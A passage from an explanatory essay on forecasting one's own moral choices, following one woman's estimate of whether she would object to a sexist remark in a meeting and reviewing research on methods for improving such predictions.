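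She first decides that objecting means saying something aloud, before the meeting moves to another subject, that the others would recognise as disapproval. Frowning doesn't count, and neither does comforting the victim afterwards. Without such a rule, she could later count almost anything as a success.

Next, she recalls ten insulting remarks made in meetings she missed but has heard about from several people. In two of these cases, a colleague she asked about, whose position was much like hers, objected. She has also heard four such remarks in person and objected once. That makes three objections on fourteen occasions, or about 21 percent. The record is small and she may remember it too favorably, but the figure is far below 80 percent and not far from the 16 percent of women who commented on sexist remarks in Swim and Hyers's experiment.

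She then asks Tom, who kept quiet at the last such meeting, what happened. He says he was still wondering whether the remark was a joke when the manager moved on. Nadia had imagined having as long as she liked to find the right words.

Nadia lists what would be different in the imagined meeting. Her manager will be there and her own appraisal is next week, but the likely victim is a close friend. Making a list alone may not help, since students who listed what might affect their test scores made the same predictions as before. Specific reminders may work better. Walsh and Ayton describe research in which thinking about how people adapt to illness improved predictions about living with it, while exercises that broadened people's attention to other parts of life had little effect. Nadia therefore pictures the moment Tom described, with a few seconds to speak and the manager looking at the next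 page. She decides that her friendship slightly outweighs the other pressures and settles on 25 percent.

Finally, she writes the number down and checks it afterwards. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting an objection as 1 and silence as 0. Lower scores are better. If Nadia stays silent, her forecast of 25 percent scores 0.25², or about 0.06, while her first guess would have scored 0.8², or 0.64. If she objects, her forecast scores about 0.56 and her first guess would have scored 0.04.

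She therefore can't tell from one meeting which forecast was better. But if she kept a record of 20 similar remarks and objected to five of them, forecasting 25 percent every time would give her a better average score (0.19) than forecasting 80 percent (0.49). She could improve further by learning which meetings are exceptions. For example, she might nearly always speak up when the manager is away.

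Keeping score may also change her behaviour, as Sherman's self-erasing predictions did. After writing down 25 percent, she may be annoyed with herself and prepare a sentence to say next time. She would probably welcome that change, even though it would make her forecast less accurate.

### Which methods have researchers tried on moral choices?

Adding detail has the most direct support, because it brought imagined choices closer to real ones in FeldmanHall and colleagues' shock experiment. The experiment compared groups, so we can't tell from it whether detail helps identify the few people who would give up most of their money.

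The evidence on starting from other people's behaviour is less direct. Epley and Dunning weren't testing whether people predict their own responses better when told the real figures for how others behaved, and neither were Morton and colleagues, who recommend giving such figures to courts.

Economists have tried their corrections on donations and public goods, and Penn and Hu found that scripts work better for public goods. Giving money to protect a forest is partly a moral choice, but it isn't much like confronting a colleague or redirecting a shock. Gilbert's method has helped people predict their feelings about dates and criticism, but there seems to be no comparable test of whether it helps them predict what they would say to a bully. Keeping score also seems untested for this kind of prediction, and it needs many similar occasions.

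Researchers could fill some of these gaps cheaply. In an experiment like the one with sexist remarks, they could tell some women how often earlier participants had objected, let others talk to one of those participants, and give the rest only a description. Each woman would estimate how likely she was to object, and some weeks later she would hear such a remark in what seemed to be an unrelated discussion. The researchers would also need a group they hadn't asked for a prediction.
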